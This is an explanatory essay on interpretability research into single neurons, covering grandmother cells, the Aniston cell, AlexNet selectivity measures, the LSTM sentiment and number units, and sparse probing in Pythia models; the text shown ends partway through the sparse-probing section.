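# The search for single neurons that explain language models: knowledge, language and safety neurons, and why the explanations break down

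## The grandmother cell, and what counts as a neuron in a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts text by computing a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a passage. Its behaviour comes from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers to improve the predictions, rather than from rules written by hand. The trained model can name the capital of France, continue a story in Portuguese or refuse to help with a crime. Interpretability researchers try to find out what inside the network produces such behaviour, often by looking for single components that each do one job. They have reported "knowledge neurons" that hold a fact, "language neurons" that handle French or Chinese, "safety neurons" that keep a model from giving harmful answers, and attention heads with equally specific functions. These names are claims about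 what the components do, and other researchers have disputed several of them.

Neuroscientists have argued for half a century about the grandmother cell, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to only one person or concept, however it is presented. Two questions from that argument apply almost unchanged to language models: how many neurons it takes to represent a concept, and whether a neuron that responds to a concept is also needed to process it.

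### Lettvin's surgeon and Konorski's gnostic units

The name "grandmother cell" comes from a joke that Jerome Lettvin, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a class around 1969. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) reprints it from a letter Lettvin wrote in 1995. In the story, an imaginary Russian neurosurgeon, Akakhi Akakhievitch, believes that specific cells hold ideas. He finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether alive or stuffed, upside down or in caricature. He then removes all of these cells (now given as "several thousand") from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*. Afterwards Portnoy remembers a red dress that walked around the house and the blintzes he ate on Thursday nights, but not who wore the dress or cooked the blintzes. He still understands what a mother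 is but cannot remember his own. Akakhievitch then moves on to grandmother cells.

Even in the joke, thousands of cells represented one mother. Gross's definition of the term also allows many cells to respond to the same grandmother in the same way, so losing one or two of them might have no effect. Gross places ensemble coding, also called population coding, at the opposite extreme. In ensemble coding, each cell responds a little differently, one to wrinkles, say, and another to several different old women, and only the pattern across the whole group identifies a particular grandmother.

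Lettvin did not know that the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had already seriously proposed much the same idea. In the lecture *Some New Ideas Concerning the Physiological Mechanisms of Perception*, Konorski (1967) started from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from the cat's visual system. Cells at an early stage responded best to small spots, cells further on to lines at a particular angle, and cells further still to corners and to bars of limited length. Each stage could build its patterns from those of the stage before, since a row of spots makes a line and two lines at right angles make a corner. But people and cats ordinarily notice faces, animals and objects rather than corners. Konorski therefore proposed further stages, ending in cells that each represent a whole perception, such as a familiar face or a known voice. He called these cells gnostic units.

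In Donald Hebb's rival theory, a perception corresponds to an assembly of interconnected cells. Konorski held that perceptions are represented "not by the assemblies of units, but by single units" on the brain's highest levels, which sounds like one cell per face. Later in the same lecture, he added that each pattern has a set of equivalent units, which is larger for things learned early in life. The two statements are consistent if "equivalent" means that each cell in the set represents the whole face by itself and the others are spares, whereas the cells in Hebb's assembly represent it as a group.

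Konorski admitted that no direct recordings supported this. Much of the indirect evidence was psychological. People recognise a familiar face at once and as a whole, and may notice that a friend looks different without immediately seeing what has changed. The rest came from the anatomy of the cortex and from brain damage. Some patients cannot recognise the faces of close acquaintances but have no trouble with other objects. Others cannot recognise letters, or cannot recognise spoken words but still recognise every other sound. A later paper, *Pathophysiological Mechanisms of Speech on the Basis of Studies on Aphasia* (Konorski, 1970), extended the scheme to single words. Patients with partial damage to the speech area keep some of their vocabulary, and the words they keep tend to be ones they learned early, used often or had feelings about. How hard a word was to pronounce made no essential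 difference. Konorski proposed that the words patients keep have more units.

These patients lose whole categories, though. A patient who can no longer recognise faces has lost the ability for all faces, including their grandmother's. *Grandmother Cells: Much Ado About Nothing* (2016) found no reported case of someone losing the ability to recognise just one highly familiar object, and took this as a sign that grandmother cells, if there are any, have no causal role. That argument is weaker than it looks, because on Konorski's account the units for any one object are scattered across a whole field of cortex. No stroke or head wound would destroy all the cells for one grandmother and spare the cells for everybody else. Only a surgeon like Lettvin's, removing those cells selectively, could do that. The equivalent operation is easy in a language model, because software can record the output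 of every unit on every word and switch off any set of them.

### Three readings of the hypothesis

The term has never had one settled meaning. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, notes that writers left open whether the cell responds to *my* grandmother or to any grandmother, and whether it responds to sight alone or also to a voice or a smell. The term also covers three hypotheses about the numbers involved, and different findings would refute each one.

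The strictest version of the grandmother cell idea allows only one neuron per concept. A second neuron with the same response would refute it, and so would a concept that survived the death of its only cell. Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch, who had recorded from single cells in epilepsy patients, rejected this version mainly on grounds of probability in *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* (Scientific American, 2013). They argued that if an electrode finds a cell for a particular actress, there must be many more such cells, because the chance of hitting the only one among billions is tiny. Neither Lettvin nor Konorski believed in this version, and people now mention it mostly to argue against it.

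A weaker hypothesis allows each concept many neurons but each neuron only one concept. Such neurons, which I'll call dedicated neurons, are what Akakhievitch found and what Konorski's sets contain. A neuron that responds to two unrelated things counts against the hypothesis. Quian Quiroga and colleagues point out that it can't be fully confirmed, since nobody can show a cell every possible thing. It also becomes impossible to refute if its defenders have enough freedom to redefine concepts. For example, if the cell for a grandmother also fires at the sight of her sister, a defender can reply that the cell's concept was "the old ladies of the family" all along.

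The psychologist Jeff Bowers defends a more restricted version of the idea. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he argues that single neurons code for *familiar* categories. Each neuron responds most strongly to one category and perhaps weakly to similar ones, and recognition happens when its firing passes a threshold. His version therefore allows a weak response to a lookalike. It is also consistent with the failure to find cells in monkeys that stand for individual, unfamiliar human faces, which some neuroscientists had taken as refuting the idea of grandmother cells. Nor does it require a brain to have enough neurons for all the faces in the world, as one objection assumes, because nobody knows all of them. Equally strong responses to several unrelated familiar things would still be a problem for Bowers.

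Sparse coding is the loosest of the three. Each concept activates a small group of neurons out of many, and a neuron can belong to more than one group. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed something close to this in 1972. According to Gross, Barlow called the cells "cardinal" cells because William James had once imagined a single "pontifical" cell at the top of the brain, and cardinals rank below popes and are more numerous. Sharing lets the same number of neurons represent more concepts. With 1,000 neurons and ten to a concept, dedicated neurons can cover 100 concepts. If groups may overlap, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible groups of ten, although the usable number is far smaller because groups that overlap too much would be easy to confuse. It would count against sparse coding if recognising a grandmother took a distinctive pattern over a large part of the population, which would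 make the code dense, or if no neuron ever turned out to serve a second concept, which would mean the neurons were dedicated.

Researchers disagree about whether sparse coding is a kind of grandmother-cell theory or its replacement. Barwich treats it as a replacement because the cells are not exclusive. *Commentary: The Value of Failure in Science* replies that a cell cannot belong to a population code if one can assign a meaning to its activity alone. *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System* spells out the underlying definition: in a distributed representation, each concept takes several neurons and each neuron takes part in several concepts, so one neuron's activity means nothing until one knows what the others are doing. But for anyone who hopes to explain a network one neuron at a time, the degree of sharing matters more than what the code is called,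 because an observer can learn a good deal from a neuron alone if it serves two concepts and almost nothing if it serves two hundred.

Researchers on artificial networks call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to one concept, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. A polysemantic neuron is by definition not a dedicated one, but it is compatible with both sparse coding and superposition. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

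### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the input into a vector, a list of numbers. The list has 768 numbers in BERT-base, a small model that Google released in 2018, and 8,192 in LLaMA-2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in BERT-base and 80 in LLaMA-2 70B. Each component of a layer takes the vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, and there is one for each token position. After the last layer, the model converts it into probabilities for words.

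Each layer contains two kinds of component. The first is the attention head, which moves information from earlier positions to the current one. It gives the current position and every earlier one a weight, with the weights adding up to one. It then takes the weighted average of transformed copies of the vectors at those positions and adds a transformed version of that average to the current residual stream. In "The cat slept because it was tired", a head that puts most of its weight on "cat" when the model processes "it" would bring over information about the cat. BERT fills in blanks instead of continuing a text, so its heads also draw on later positions.

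The other component is the feed-forward block, often called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). It processes every position separately, and it contains the neurons. If h is the incoming vector, written as a row of d numbers, and small constant terms are left out, the block computes

activation(hW1)W2

Here W1 is a table of learned numbers with d rows and m columns, where m is usually several times d (in BERT-base, m is 3,072). Multiplying h by W1 gives m numbers, each measuring how well h matches one column of W1. The activation function then changes each number separately. A common choice, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. W2, with m rows and d columns, then turns the m numbers back into a vector of length d for the residual stream.

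A neuron in a language model is one of those m hidden units. Neuron number i consists of a column of W1, call it kᵢ, and the matching row of W2, its output vector vᵢ. Its activation on a token is the single number aᵢ = activation(h·kᵢ), and the block as a whole adds

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

to the residual stream. A neuron's repertoire is therefore small. It adds more or less of one fixed vector, depending on how well the input matches one fixed direction. The activation function is also the reason to treat these units as candidates for meaning in the first place. Without it W1 and W2 would multiply out into a single table, and one could mix the hidden units together in endless ways without changing what the block computes.

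Many newer models, including LLaMA-2, have a gated block: (activation(hW_gate) × hW_up)W_down, where × multiplies number by number. Each neuron then has two input columns, and its activation is the product of two matches. The activation can therefore be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so the same neuron can add its output vector on some texts and subtract it on others, and the two kinds of text may have nothing in common.

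BERT-base has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total, and LLaMA-2 70B has 80 layers of 28,672, or about 2.29 million. They have far fewer attention heads: 144 in BERT-base and 5,120 in LLaMA-2 70B. Quian Quiroga and colleagues estimate that the human medial temporal lobe, the memory region they recorded from, has about a billion nerve cells. The word "neuron" is a loose analogy, because a brain cell fires pulses over time, while a unit in a feed-forward block outputs one number per token.

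### Responding and being needed

Akakhievitch had two kinds of evidence, and searches in language models rely on the same two. He got the first by showing his subjects mothers of every description and noting which cells responded. Researchers do the equivalent with a model when they run it on a large amount of text, record a neuron's activations, and look for what the passages with high values have in common. The aim is to measure selectivity, which is how far the neuron responds to one kind of input and not to others.

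The surgeon then operated. The equivalent in a model is ablation, in which the researcher replaces a neuron's activation with zero or its average value and looks at what the model loses. It may lose a fact, or its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, may rise generally. Activation patching is a gentler intervention. The researcher copies a neuron's activation from one run or model into another and checks whether the behaviour transfers too. Both methods also work on attention heads and groups of neurons.

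The two kinds of evidence can disagree, as a toy example shows. A model is supposed to continue French text with "le" and English text with "the". It computes a score and outputs "le" if the score is above zero and "the" if it is below. Neurons A and B both have activation 1 on French and 0 on English, and each adds 4 to the score when active. Neuron C has activation 1 on every text and subtracts 4. The rest of the model always adds 1.

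| Intervention | Score on French text | Score on English text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5, "le" | −3, "the" |
| A set to zero | 1, "le" | −3, "the" |
| A and B set to zero | −3, "the" (wrong) | −3, "the" |
| C set to zero | 9, "le" | 1, "le" (wrong) |
| C set to its average | 5, "le" | −3, "the" |
| A's activation copied from the French run | 5, "le" | 1, "le" (wrong) |

Neuron A is perfectly selective for French, but the model does not need it because B does the same job. Neuron C carries no information about which language the text is in, yet setting it to zero ruins the model's English. A researcher who searched for neurons by their response to language would find A and B but miss C. If the researcher instead zeroed one neuron at a time, they would find only C, and might well call it the English neuron because zeroing it breaks the English.

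The choice of intervention matters as much as the choice of neuron. C's average is its usual value, so replacing C with the average changes nothing, and a neuron that looked essential now looks unnecessary. Removing A also has no effect on the output, but copying its activation from the French run into the English one makes the model write French. A is therefore sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary, and a researcher who reports only the ablation will draw the opposite conclusion about it from one who reports only the patching.

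## Cells for one person or object in the brain and in early networks

Konorski had no recordings to support his gnostic units. The best-known recordings of cells resembling them came from people with epilepsy that drugs could not control. To find where the seizures began, surgeons had placed electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus and helps form memories. The patients stayed in hospital for about a week, until enough seizures had occurred, while fine wires at the electrode tips recorded the firing of individual cells.

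### The Jennifer Aniston cell

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues studied eight such patients in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005). In a first session, they showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, six times each for one second, and noted which pictures made a cell fire. Later the same day, they showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing whose picture had made a cell fire. They counted firing as a response only if it exceeded the resting average by five standard deviations and included at least two spikes (the electrical pulses that cells send).

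One cell in the left hippocampus fired to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and to none of the other 80 pictures in the session. It was otherwise nearly silent, but a picture of Aniston produced almost five spikes within about a third of a second. The 80 pictures that produced no response included some of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, which is odd for a cell that should respond to her however she is presented. In an experiment the next day, the cell also fired to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*.

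Another patient had a cell that fired to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, and her written name. It did not fire to other women dressed as Catwoman. A face and a written name share no visual features, so the cell must have been responding to her identity. In a third case, the electrode recorded a response to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient thought both buildings were the Opera House, so the response followed the patient's belief rather than the architecture.

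Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded 993 "units", each a stream of similar spikes from one cell or from several that the electrode could not tell apart. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture. The researchers scored how well each responsive unit's spike counts separated the pictures of one person or object from all the rest, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They called a unit invariant if it scored higher for those pictures than for 99 random groups of the same size. Fifty-one units passed, about 5% of those recorded, with a median score of 0.94.

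Eight of the 51 recordings showed responses to two different people or things. Six of those eight mixed signals from several cells, so they don't rule out one concept per cell, since two cells with one concept each would produce the same recording. The other two were clean recordings of a single cell responding to both. The Aniston cell responded to more than one person or thing only later, when the researchers tested it with a different set of pictures.

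### How many concepts per cell

A half-hour session covers about 90 pictures, but an adult can recognise perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 different things. Even if a cell responds to only one person or object during the session, more than 99% of the possibilities remain untested. Showing 10,000 pictures at the same pace would take about 55 hours, and the recording conditions can change within a few hours. Researchers therefore cannot rule out further responses by testing, but they can use statistics to estimate the largest number there are likely to be.

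Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, defined a cell's sparseness, a, as the fraction of all recognisable things to which it responds. A grandmother cell for one out of U things has a = 1/U, and a cell in a fully distributed code has a of about one half. If every value of a is equally likely beforehand, and a cell responds to s out of S pictures, the probability density of a becomes

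(S + 1) × C(S, s) × aˢ × (1 − a)ˢ⁻ˢ′, with the last exponent equal to S − s

where C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures out of S. For a cell that responds to one picture in 100, the most probable value of a is 1%, which would be 100 things for a person who recognises 10,000. A cell that ignores all 100 pictures still has a 5% chance of responding to more than 2.9% of things, or 290 out of 10,000.

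The number of responsive cells is therefore better evidence of how selective the cells are than any one cell's record. An average session had 42 units and 88 pictures, or 3,696 pairs. If every cell responded to exactly one thing in 10,000, the researchers should have seen one response about every three sessions. They found about eight responsive units per session, and 16 pictures that made at least one unit fire. They found cells like the Aniston cell much too often for each to respond to only one concept.

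From 1,425 units recorded over 34 sessions, Waydo and colleagues estimated that each person or object activates between 0.2% and 1% of the roughly one billion cells in the medial temporal lobe. At 0.54%, the average under their stricter criterion, each person or object would activate about five million cells, and each cell would respond to between 50 and 150 people or objects. At 0.23%, the most probable value under the same criterion, each person or object would activate a little over two million cells. These are upper limits, partly because many cells near an electrode stay silent throughout a session and are not counted. The choice of pictures also makes responses more likely. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) explains that researchers choose them to suit each patient's background and interests. Quian Quiroga has since estimated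 about a million cells per concept, or fewer.

The model behind the estimate assumes that all cells have the same sparseness, and it fits the data imperfectly. At a sparseness of 0.54%, it predicts 16 responsive units per session, twice as many as the researchers found. Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, reanalysed the 2005 data without assuming equal sparseness and found two populations of cells. If some cells are much more selective than the average of 50 to 150 things per cell and others much less, that average may describe hardly any actual cell.

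Waydo and colleagues also say the cells may track which things are recent or familiar rather than identify them. If a memory system that does this holds only a few hundred things at a time, a cell that responds to 0.5% of them responds to one or two. This interpretation of the data supports dedicated neurons most strongly, though each thing would still activate millions of cells.

### Bowers and his critics

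In 2009, Bowers argued in *Psychological Review* that selective cells like these support theories with dedicated neurons. Quian Quiroga and Gabriel Kreiman, who had both worked on the Aniston recordings, wrote one of two replies published in 2010. They did not accept that they had found grandmother cells. Some of their cells fired to more than one concept, usually to related ones. One responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda from *Star Wars*, another to two basketball players, and another to four researchers who had worked with the patient. Rey and colleagues later recorded, four weeks before Prince William and Kate Middleton's wedding, a cell that responded to both of them. A defender of grandmother cells could still argue that the *Star Wars* cell represents a single concept, Jedi.

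The other reply, Plaut and McClelland's *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, concerned what a recording could prove even in principle. Bowers had written that the critical question is whether a neuron *codes for* more than one thing, not whether it *responds to* more than one. Plaut and McClelland illustrated the difficulty with an older model of reading that has one unit per word. When the model is given "blur", the unit for "blue" also becomes partly active because the words look alike. A dedicated unit can therefore respond to several things, just as a shared unit does, so researchers can't tell from a unit's activity alone which kind it is.

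They suggested that "codes for" must refer to where the network stores its knowledge. Deleting the unit for "time" from the reading model stops it from recognising "time" as a word. On that interpretation, Bowers needs evidence of what happens when a cell is missing, which the recordings from patients do not provide. The known effects of damage to the medial temporal lobe don't help Bowers either. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that people who have lost parts of it on both sides can generally still perceive images normally. Rey, Gori and colleagues, in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, argue that the cells mostly lack sensory detail, which the neocortex supplies, and that this suits them for memory. The Aniston cell probably has more to do with remembering her than with recognising her face.

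Bowers also tried to reconcile dedicated neurons with Waydo's estimate by suggesting that the 50 to 150 things might all be the same person. Plaut and McClelland pointed out that the estimate already counts distinct things. If each cell responded to only one thing, a sparseness of 0.2% or more would mean that the patient could recognise at most 500 things.

Plaut and McClelland's main objection was that nobody has said what counts as one thing, which seems clearer for a grandmother than for a piece of toast. Their example was the piece that Bowers ate on the morning of 28 February 2009. He recognised it as toast immediately although he had never seen it before, so he can't have had a cell for that particular piece. He might have a cell for toast in general, but however many cells are added for different kinds of toast, some distinction that occasionally matters will have no cell. The alternative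 is to store a unit for every piece ever eaten and recognise the next piece by the combined response of them all. Plaut and McClelland count that as a distributed representation, since the knowledge is spread over many units.

Bowers replied that a theory of familiar things needs a cell for a particular tulip only if the person can tell that tulip from others. Otherwise one tulip cell is enough, and cells at other levels of the visual system supply the detail. This is a reasonable answer to the toast example, and it makes the number of concepts testable by finding out what a person can tell apart. But by the same test, Lisa Kudrow and Aniston are two concepts, since anyone who watches *Friends* can tell them apart, and the cell fired to both. To keep calling it an Aniston cell, Bowers would have to show that its response to Kudrow was weaker and fell below the threshold for recognition.

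### Networks that hold several words at once

Bowers's other argument came from artificial networks, where a researcher can examine every unit. If dedicated units are wasteful, a network free to find its own solution shouldn't learn them. Bowers thought it would have to learn them to hold several things in memory at once, because of what Christoph von der Malsburg had named the superposition catastrophe.

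Suppose a network represents four words on four units. "Dog" activates units 1 and 2, "cat" activates 3 and 4, "hen" 1 and 3, and "pig" 2 and 4. Each word has its own pattern, and there is no confusion as long as the words come one at a time. But if the network must remember "dog" and "cat" together, all four units are active, and "hen" and "pig" together would produce exactly the same result. The blend does not reveal which pair went in. With one dedicated unit per word, every pair produces a different pattern. (The superposition of features in language models also involves overlapping patterns, but the catastrophe occurs only when too many of them are active at once.)

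Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014), in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, trained a recurrent network, which retains a trace of earlier inputs by feeding the activity of its hidden units back into them at the next step. When the network had to hold several words at once, it developed units for single letters and single words, and it developed more of them as the number of words increased. These units were perfectly selective, meaning that every word in a unit's category activated the unit more than any word outside the category did. No such units appeared when the network learned words one at a time.

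In a follow-up, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) defined the conditions more precisely. They used a network with 200 hidden units and an artificial language of 1,000 possible consonant-vowel-consonant words. They trained the network either on single words or on lists of up to nine, with a vocabulary of either 30 or 300 words. A hidden unit's score for a letter was its lowest activation on any word with that letter minus its highest activation on any word without it. Any positive score therefore means that the unit perfectly separates words with the letter from words without it.

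Selective units appeared only when the network learned lists from the large vocabulary, and this held in five repetitions of the experiment. Of the 200 units, 33 had selectivity scores above 0.1 in absolute value, and together they covered 23 of the 30 letters. Four of these units were reversed, with low activity for their letter. The network trained on lists from the small vocabulary had no such units. It could recall familiar words but failed almost completely on new ones. Bowers and colleagues think it had learned to resolve ambiguous blends by defaulting to familiar words, and that 300 words produced too many possible blends for this to work, so the network learned to represent the letters separately.

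They also removed the selective units one at a time, which is the test that the patients' recordings lacked. Removing two of the four reversed units made the network fail on nearly every word *without* the unit's letter. Removing any of the other 29 hardly affected such words. With those 29, words that contained the letter failed 25% of the time on average, but the results for individual units varied enormously:

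| Unit removed | Selectivity score | Failures on words with its letter |
|---|---|---|
| First unit for "i" | 0.42 | 100% |
| Second unit for "i" | 0.99 | 0% |
| Only unit for "x" | 0.86 | 0% |
| Unit for "k" | 0.73 | 33% |

The network did not need its most selective unit. A spare copy might explain this for the second "i" unit, but "x" had no spare, so some information about "x" must have been in units that the selectivity score missed.

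These experiments show that a network can learn dedicated units that nobody designed, and that whether it does depends partly on the task. They are weaker evidence about larger systems. The input already had a separate unit for every letter, so a hidden unit for "k" only had to preserve a distinction the researchers had supplied. The networks were also tiny, and Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) concede in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that size, rather than the demands of memory, may explain why such units appear there and not in larger networks. They also cite reports of very selective units in image-generating networks, for which the superposition catastrophe isn't an issue.

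### Measuring selectivity in AlexNet

Gale, Bowers and colleagues looked for dedicated units in AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and whose success helped start the current era of neural networks. Other researchers had reported "object detectors" in similar networks. Gale and colleagues suspected that this result depended on the measure of selectivity, so they applied several measures to the same 5,210 hidden units, using the 721,536 photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly.

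One unit looks like a detector for monarch butterflies. Selectivity measures use recall, the share of a class's images that activate the unit above some threshold, and specificity, the share of all other images that don't.

| Measure | Calculation | Monarch unit |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the 60 most activating images that belong to one class | 0.98 |
| Class-conditional mean selectivity | (mean for the class − mean for all other images) / (sum of the two means) | 0.92 |
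| Recall at perfect precision | Share of the class that activates the unit more than every image outside the class | 0.08 or less |
| Maximum informedness | Recall + specificity − 1, at the best threshold | 0.82 |

An earlier study had required a precision above 0.75 for an object detector, and the monarch unit meets that threshold, since 59 of its top 60 images are monarchs. But the set contained 1,241 monarchs, and the other 1,182 were not in the top 60. Seventy-two of them did not activate the unit at all. Precision here covers only the 60 images that activated the unit most, out of more than 700,000, so it does not show how the unit responds to the rest. Looking only at a unit's top images has the same limitation.

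Mean selectivity has a different fault. Most images leave most of these units at zero, so the average for "all other images" is tiny and almost any class with a few strong responses scores high. A unit that responds to a single photograph of a class and to nothing else scores a perfect 1, the same as a true grandmother cell. The score can also be too low. A unit with an activation of 0.9 on every image of one class and 0.8 on everything else separates the class perfectly but scores only 0.06. One AlexNet unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, although the most common class among its top images was orangutans. In one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units examined scored above 0.9 on mean selectivity, but only 14 did so on precision.

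Gale and colleagues found no unit that completely separated its class of images from all others. The strictest measure, recall at perfect precision, is the share of a class's images that activate a unit more strongly than every image outside the class. A grandmother cell would score 1, but the best unit in AlexNet scored 0.08.

The monarch unit has an informedness of 0.82, a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. Gale and colleagues also report that over 99% of the images above the unit's best threshold are not monarchs, though their own counts allow about 98.7% at most. A unit can have high informedness and still fire mostly for other images if its class is rare, as monarchs are. Suppose a unit for one of 1,000 equally common classes has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, so its informedness is 0.75. Out of 100,000 images, 100 belong to the class, and the unit fires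 for 80 of them. It also fires for 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 images. Only 80 of the 5,075 images it fires for, or about 1.6%, belong to the class.

Such a unit is useless as a detector on its own, but it could be useful in a group. It is 16 times as likely to fire for its class as for anything else, so its firing multiplies the odds of that class by 16. If three such units erred independently and all fired, the probability of the class would rise from 0.1% to about 80%. A network can therefore recognise butterflies reliably without a reliable butterfly unit. Units that share an input rarely err independently, so a real network would need more than three.

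Gale and colleagues also tested a popular way to find out what a unit represents, which is to generate images that activate it as strongly as possible. They showed volunteers 100 such images per unit and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for only 3% of the units in one hidden layer, compared with 59% in the output layer, where training assigns each unit a category. Even for those hidden units, the object people named matched the class of the photograph that activated the unit most less than a quarter of the time.

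The monarch unit may still have a single meaning. Gale and colleagues think it responds to some unknown visual feature that monarchs have more often than other things do. They cite an ablation study in which removing the most selective units tended to harm recognition of the matching categories more than recognition of other categories, as one would expect if the units contributed such features. If the feature were, say, a particular pattern of orange and black, the unit might detect it perfectly and still be a poor butterfly detector. The measures can't rule this out, because they compare a unit only with the 1,000 categories that people chose for the photographs.

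## Single neurons with one clear job

Researchers have found stronger candidates in language models than any unit in AlexNet, and have tested some of them by switching them off or setting them to a chosen value. The two best-known examples, from 2017 and 2019, are in LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a kind of recurrent network that transformers have since replaced in nearly all language models.

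An LSTM reads text one step at a time. Each unit has a memory cell that holds one number, and learned gates control how much of the old number the cell keeps and how much new information it takes in. A unit can therefore hold a value over many words, whereas a neuron in a transformer's feed-forward block has no such memory.

### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI trained an LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model was trained only to predict the next byte, which in English is usually the next character, and the reviews were not labelled as favourable or unfavourable. The researchers then ran labelled reviews through the model, recorded the final cell values of all 4,096 units, and trained a simple classifier on those values to tell positive reviews from negative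 ones. They penalised the classifier for the total size of its weights, which pushes most weights to zero. Of the units that still contributed, one contributed much more than the others.

On IMDB film reviews, this unit's final values formed two clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single cut-off between the clusters classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly. A classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%, and the best system of the time reached 94.09%.

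The small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% shows that the other units add little to what this one unit holds about sentiment. Radford and colleagues took it to suggest that this unit holds almost everything the model retains about sentiment. But the other units would also add little if hundreds of them held weaker copies of the same information. Training a classifier on the other 4,095 units alone would test this, and the paper doesn't report doing so.

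The researchers also held the unit at +1 or −1 while the model wrote reviews. At +1 it praised hammocks and trousers, and at −1 every sample contained complaints. Some of the −1 samples also contained praise, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones. The evidence therefore shows that the sentiment neuron is selective and that forcing it is enough to change the tone of a review. The researchers did not test whether the model needs the unit, which would have required an ablation.

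Transformers seem to handle sentiment differently. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a single direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream that carries sentiment from one component to another. Many neurons write to this direction. One activates on "however" or "on the other hand" after something negative, and another on negative words that follow a contraction such as "don't". A researcher can still read sentiment from one number, but that number is a weighted sum over the whole residual stream, and each of these neurons adds a small correction to it.

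### Two units for singular and plural

In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to agree with "boy", although "cars" is closer. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) studied how an LSTM gets this right. The network had 1,300 units in two layers and was trained on Wikipedia. An answer counted as correct if the network gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers then repeated the test with each unit set to zero in turn.

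Two units mattered far more than the rest:

| Sentence type | Intact network | Unit 776 at zero | Unit 988 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | 63.7% | little change |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | little change | 54.0% |
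| The boys greet | 100% | little change | little change |

Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. Lakretz and colleagues call them "grandmother" cells, citing Bowers, and got similar results in networks trained from other random starting points. Finding unit 988 required their carefully constructed sentences. On a collection of natural sentences, zeroing unit 776 cut accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but zeroing unit 988 had no comparable effect.

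The researchers also explained how the two units work. At the subject, each unit's gates let in the noun's number. They then stay mostly shut to new input, so "cars" does not overwrite "boy", and the stored value reaches the output when the verb is due. Another unit, 1150, appears to control the gates. Its activity rises between the subject and its verb and drops sharply after that verb, even when another verb comes between them. Its connections to the gates of 776 and 988 are exceptionally strong, and while it is active they push both units to keep their old value and ignore new input. A follow-up paper, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), describes such units as signalling when to store and release number.

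The evidence for units 776 and 988 shows both selectivity and causal effect, and it includes the ablation that was missing for the sentiment neuron. But other units also carry number. In "the boys greet", zeroing any single unit did not substantially hurt performance. Lakretz and colleagues found ten more "short-range" units, which store the number of the most recent noun. Zeroing all ten hurt performance on the easy sentences significantly more than zeroing random groups of ten. The two long-range units almost always encoded the correct number even when the network chose the wrong verb, possibly because the short-range units had more combined influence on the output.

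### Sparse probing and the French neuron

Zeroing every unit in turn is slow in a large model, and it misses any neuron whose function other neurons can take over. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) instead searched for neurons that respond selectively to a particular property of a text. They used probes, simple classifiers that predict a labelled property from a model's activations. An ordinary probe can draw on thousands of neurons, so its success reveals little about any one of them. In sparse probing, the researcher limits the probe to k neurons and measures its accuracy as k falls, in this case from 256 to 1.

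If the probe still works at k = 1, a single neuron separates texts with the property from texts without it. If the probe works with three neurons but fails with one, it needs a combination. Finding the best group is hard because even a layer of 2,048 neurons contains about 1.4 billion groups of three. Gurnee and colleagues therefore usually trained a probe on many neurons, dropped those with the smallest weights, and repeated the process. They tested over 100 properties in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models came from Pythia, a family of transformers that the research group EleutherAI built for studies like this.

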